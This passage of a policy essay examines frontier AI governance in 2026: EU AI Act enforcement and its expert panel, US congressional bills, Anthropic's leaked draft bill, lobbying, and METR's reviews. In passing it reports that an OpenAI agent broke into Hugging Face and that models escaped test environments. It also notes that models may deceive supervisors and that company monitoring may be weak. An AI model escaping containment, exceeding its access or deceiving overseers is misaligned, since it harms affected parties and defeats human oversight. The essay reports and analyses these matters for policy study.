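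The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". Members can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it should count as a systemic-risk model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The alert must give reasons and facts, and more than half the members must support it, or 31 on a full panel. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to demand information, evaluate the model, require changes or close the case, but the panel can't force it to act.

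Getting evidence from a developer is harder. The member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must then convince the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. If the request succeeds, only that member and up to two colleagues may see the documents. Most members voting on an alert might therefore be relying on three people's account of the evidence. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid.

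Despite these limits, the panel could examine a developer's models more directly than Congress's technical advisers can, because the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. Abate is also on the scientific panel. This may help the two bodies work together, but it makes the panel slightly less separate from the regulator it advises.

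The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers if these fail, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers did not get one because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Talking first is probably quicker, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer avoided a formal request because it gave good answers.

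The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Better technical drafting of the code of practice could not have solved this. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out that the code only helps developers meet existing obligations and cannot add new ones. If the exemption applies, only legislators can narrow it.

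The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models and self-improving AI. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU and what they changed as a result. Choosing these questions is a good use of alignment expertise, because a vague request would let a company describe only the incidents it had already made public.

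A company's answers are still only its own account. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. One of the three groups is The Future Society, which the panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led. The panel's independence rules specifically bar ties to AI developers, but handle links with campaigning groups through members' declarations.

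### What delegation gained and cost

The code arrived quickly, but delegating technical work doesn't always save time. The Act left the details of its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, mainly to European standards bodies, and their standards were late. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The code's chairs had a fixed deadline, the authority to settle disagreements and a Commission that could write the rules itself if they failed. These conditions probably contributed more to the code's speed than the decision to delegate.

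Delegation also produced much more detail than legislators could have agreed on, and experts can revise the code without reopening the Act, which is particularly valuable for alignment tests. But Article 56 only requires the AI Office to encourage revision "as appropriate" and sets no date, so a requirement could become outdated in the code almost as easily as in a statute.

The July 2026 amendments loosened political control a little further. The Act had let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a formal decision that representatives of national governments vote on. Legislators removed this step because codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission must now consider the opinion of a board of national representatives and then publish its own assessment of whether a code is adequate.

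Members of the European Parliament had even less control over the code. The lead members of the Parliament's working group on the Act's implementation reacted to the code on 16 July 2025, six days after it was published. In August the Parliament's research service published a short briefing, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), *The European Union's AI code of practice*, similar to the notes that Britain's POST writes. The briefing helped members understand the code, but by then they could not change it.

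That matters because the experts decided which dangers every developer must assess and when a developer can do without outside testing, and both choices involve judging how much risk the public should accept. Elected members could have had some influence over these choices, without drafting anything, if the chairs had published the near-final text for two weeks, with reasons for each important change since March and the minutes of their meetings with companies. The code was already ten weeks late, so a short further delay would have done little harm.

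## The 2026 frontier AI bills in Congress and who supplied the expertise

The European Union passed a law and then had experts fill in the details, but Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In 2026 the main proposals differed most over who would test the models and what the government could do about a bad result. Two House members, a group of senators and the AI company Anthropic each worked on a proposal.

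### A House draft and its revision

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Obernolte is unusual in Congress because he has a master's degree in AI, though it dates from the 1990s, before today's language models.

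The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would have written existing federal programmes into law. Trahan's fellow House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group complained to Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

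Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, undergo independent audits, and report serious safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security. The duties vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), although California's working group had advised against thresholds of that kind.

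In their account of the revision, posted on the press-release site Capitol Releases, the sponsors credit feedback from "stakeholders" for narrower limits on state law and sharper rules on auditing and reporting. Two published versions seven weeks apart are better evidence of outside influence than a hearing transcript, because anyone can compare them. But the sponsors' account doesn't identify which group asked for which change. Democrats' anger may have done more than technical advice to narrow the limits on state law, while the auditing changes look more like the work of specialists.

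Some of those specialists liked the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wanted some flaws fixed. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

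The bill has three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in early September. Other AI bills had cleared committee, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### Government testers and the Senate talks

A narrower proposal would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its staff test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Without a statute, a commerce secretary can shrink the office or change what it does, much as the head of GAO could reorganise that agency's technology team.

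Making CAISI permanent would give the government its own testers, who work for neither a developer nor a campaign group. It would not by itself force a company to hand over a model, set standards for private evaluators, override state laws, or allow anyone to block a release. Congress would have to grant those powers separately.

Senators were discussing some of those powers in September. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides, a person familiar with the talks and a lobbyist involved in them. The bill's text was not public at that point, so at least one lobbyist knew more about it than most independent researchers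 could.

The senators had not settled who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. This decision would also determine whose expertise counted after the law passed, which may matter more than who advises on the bill's text.

By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the committee would not act before the November election, and Cruz said any markup would have to wait until the weeks after it. He had already cancelled a markup in the summer to concentrate on child safety. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) cites President Trump's opposition to regulation as another obstacle.

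Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The committee chairs who decide which experts to invite will also change.

### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. Three people had told Politico about their efforts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). A complete bill is a large subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense, but an office that accepts it also accepts the details the company chose.

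In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The table also includes the terms of the Senate talks.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate talks (September) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent evaluators, subject to standards or licensing | Undecided | Independent evaluators who certify themselves |
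| Blocking a model | Easier than under Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim | Government can block a release, and the developer can challenge this in court | Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
| State law | Overrides state frontier AI laws but not, for example, child safety laws | Overrides state AI laws | Similar to FRONTIER, but also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

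Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Bullock, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The fee rule doesn't remove that incentive, because an evaluator still wants the developer to hire it again.

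Bullock's worry has good support from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which one mattered most. The problem could be worse for AI, because checking whether a model is hiding something is much harder than checking a chimney, which makes a lenient audit harder to catch.

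To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. A judge would then decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator.

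Judges usually give some weight to an agency's technical findings because the agency knows more about the subject than they do. Under this draft, a judge with no background in alignment would have to choose between the department's experts and the developer's, and the developer would know its model far better than anyone else in court. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

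The numbers in the threshold match those in California's law, but California uses them to define the disasters that a developer must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to define what the government must prove is about to happen. Alignment research seldom produces that kind of proof. For example, a test might show that a model deceives its supervisors without showing that it will soon kill anyone. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July hurt nobody, so the department might have struggled to get an order even after that escape.

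The draft would also be hard to update. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Because the draft would override state laws, including Illinois's requirement for annual audits from 2028, only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

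Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. These proposals are much tougher than the October draft. But a committee can't copy clauses from an essay, so lawmakers should ask Anthropic for the bill text that goes with it.

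### Lobbying and the charge of capture

Anthropic and OpenAI began lobbying on a small scale. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $24 million in 2024. These totals predate the current bills and cover every subject a company lobbied on. Companies must list issues and bill numbers on the disclosure forms, but they don't have to name the members they met or attach the text they offered. The public learned what was in Anthropic's draft from a leak.

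AI companies and their investors also fund election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Lobbying totals leave out this money, though it may do more than lobbying to get a member's attention.

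Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how industry might capture American AI rules. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some aims. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named advocacy. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence researchers, for instance through funding. Nine mentioned information management, seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned "cultural capture" through status, in which officials defer to people they admire.

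These counts come from only 17 interviews, so they show what well-informed people were worried about but give little evidence of how often each method works. The experts' inside knowledge of AI policy makes their accounts useful, but they may share the same suspicions. The interviews also took place before Congress had a serious frontier AI bill to weaken.

Four of the channels fit Anthropic's draft quite well. Circulating a full text is advocacy, and it also sets the agenda, because everyone else then argues about the company's clauses. Keeping the draft confidential let Anthropic control who could comment on it. Status probably helped too, since Anthropic has built its name on taking safety seriously, and an aide may check its text less carefully than one from a company with a worse reputation. Academic capture played no obvious part, and the press worked against the company.

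The charge that Anthropic acted in its own interest is strong. It would face lenient evaluators and no separate rules in California, New York or Illinois, and the government would have to win in court before stopping a model. Hashim concludes that business interests outweighed safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

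But part of that fear may be reasonable. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious" executive branch. An official who can block a model on safety grounds could use that power to punish a company for its politics, and courts normally protect against that. The Senate negotiators offered a better compromise, which lets the government act first and the company appeal. This keeps a judge involved without leaving a dangerous model in use during the appeal.

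Developers also know things that others don't. Even Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic has first-hand experience of all three, including incidents of its own models leaving their test environments. A committee could adopt those clauses and reject the ones on courts and evaluators.

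None of this yet meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires policy to move away from the public interest, because Congress has not adopted any of the draft. Critics compared the draft with a published rival within days of the leak, and Anthropic made some concessions. If the draft had stayed private until a member introduced it, the same clauses might have reached a committee with a respectable sponsor and far less scrutiny.

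### What outside evaluators saw

A committee could ask independent experts to check a company's claims, as long as those experts can see the evidence. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had unusual access to Anthropic in autumn 2026, but no federal law required the company to provide it.

In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters for anyone writing a law because limited capability becomes less reassuring with each new model.

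METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of its doubts came from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislative aide who carefully read everything Anthropic published could therefore have come away too confident.

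The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed on 5 November. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

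That is a respectable reason to keep something from competitors. But legislators then have to rely on METR's summary for one of the most important facts about the industry, and on Anthropic's decision about how much of the evidence to release. An independent expert without METR's access would have to rely on them too.

The FRONTIER Act would solve part of this problem. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), developers could keep sensitive material out of public reports but would have to give the regulator unredacted copies. The bill would also exempt the assessments from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so journalists and outside researchers could not use it to get them. FOIA does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could still ask the regulator for the full reports. However, few committees have staff with the technical knowledge to understand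 them.

### Who pays the experts

When legislators can't examine the evidence, they look at who vouches for it, and so the funding of AI safety groups became a political target. In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism, the movement whose donors paid for much of the early work on catastrophic AI risk. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, dismissed Anthropic's plan as "regulatory capture" after Amodei's November essay.

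Anthropic and its early supporters do have links to some safety groups. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the company and also funds much of the AI safety field, as came out in the dispute over the Horizon fellowships. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also helped found the political network that received Anthropic's $20 million. When his group asks for changes to the FRONTIER Act, a congressional office has good reason to check whether those changes would help Anthropic.

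The reaction to Anthropic's leaked draft helps show how far such links determine what groups say. Encode had sponsored SB 1047 alongside the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions from Moskovitz's foundation. Yet Encode's general counsel said the draft made him "viscerally angry". This is good evidence that Anthropic does not control these groups, since a front for the company would be expected to defend its bill. It is weaker evidence that they are independent of their donors, because a donor who fears an AI catastrophe would also want a tougher bill than Anthropic's.

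Funding is a reason to check a claim and can explain why someone chose to study a subject, but it can't show that the claim is false. Bullock's prediction about lenient auditors is as sound as the evidence from Gujarat and similar markets, whoever funds LawAI. Anyone can read the clause to test Calvin's complaint about what the court must consider. Likewise, Anthropic's proposals on containment could be good engineering even if the company drafted the rest of the bill to protect itself.

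An evaluator's funding matters more when nobody else can check its work. METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring rests partly on examples that the public hasn't seen, so a sceptical senator has to decide whether to trust METR. The senator can fairly ask who funds METR, where its staff used to work and what Anthropic could do if it disliked a review. A second evaluator with different funders and the same access would help more than any disclosure form, because the senator could see whether the two agreed.
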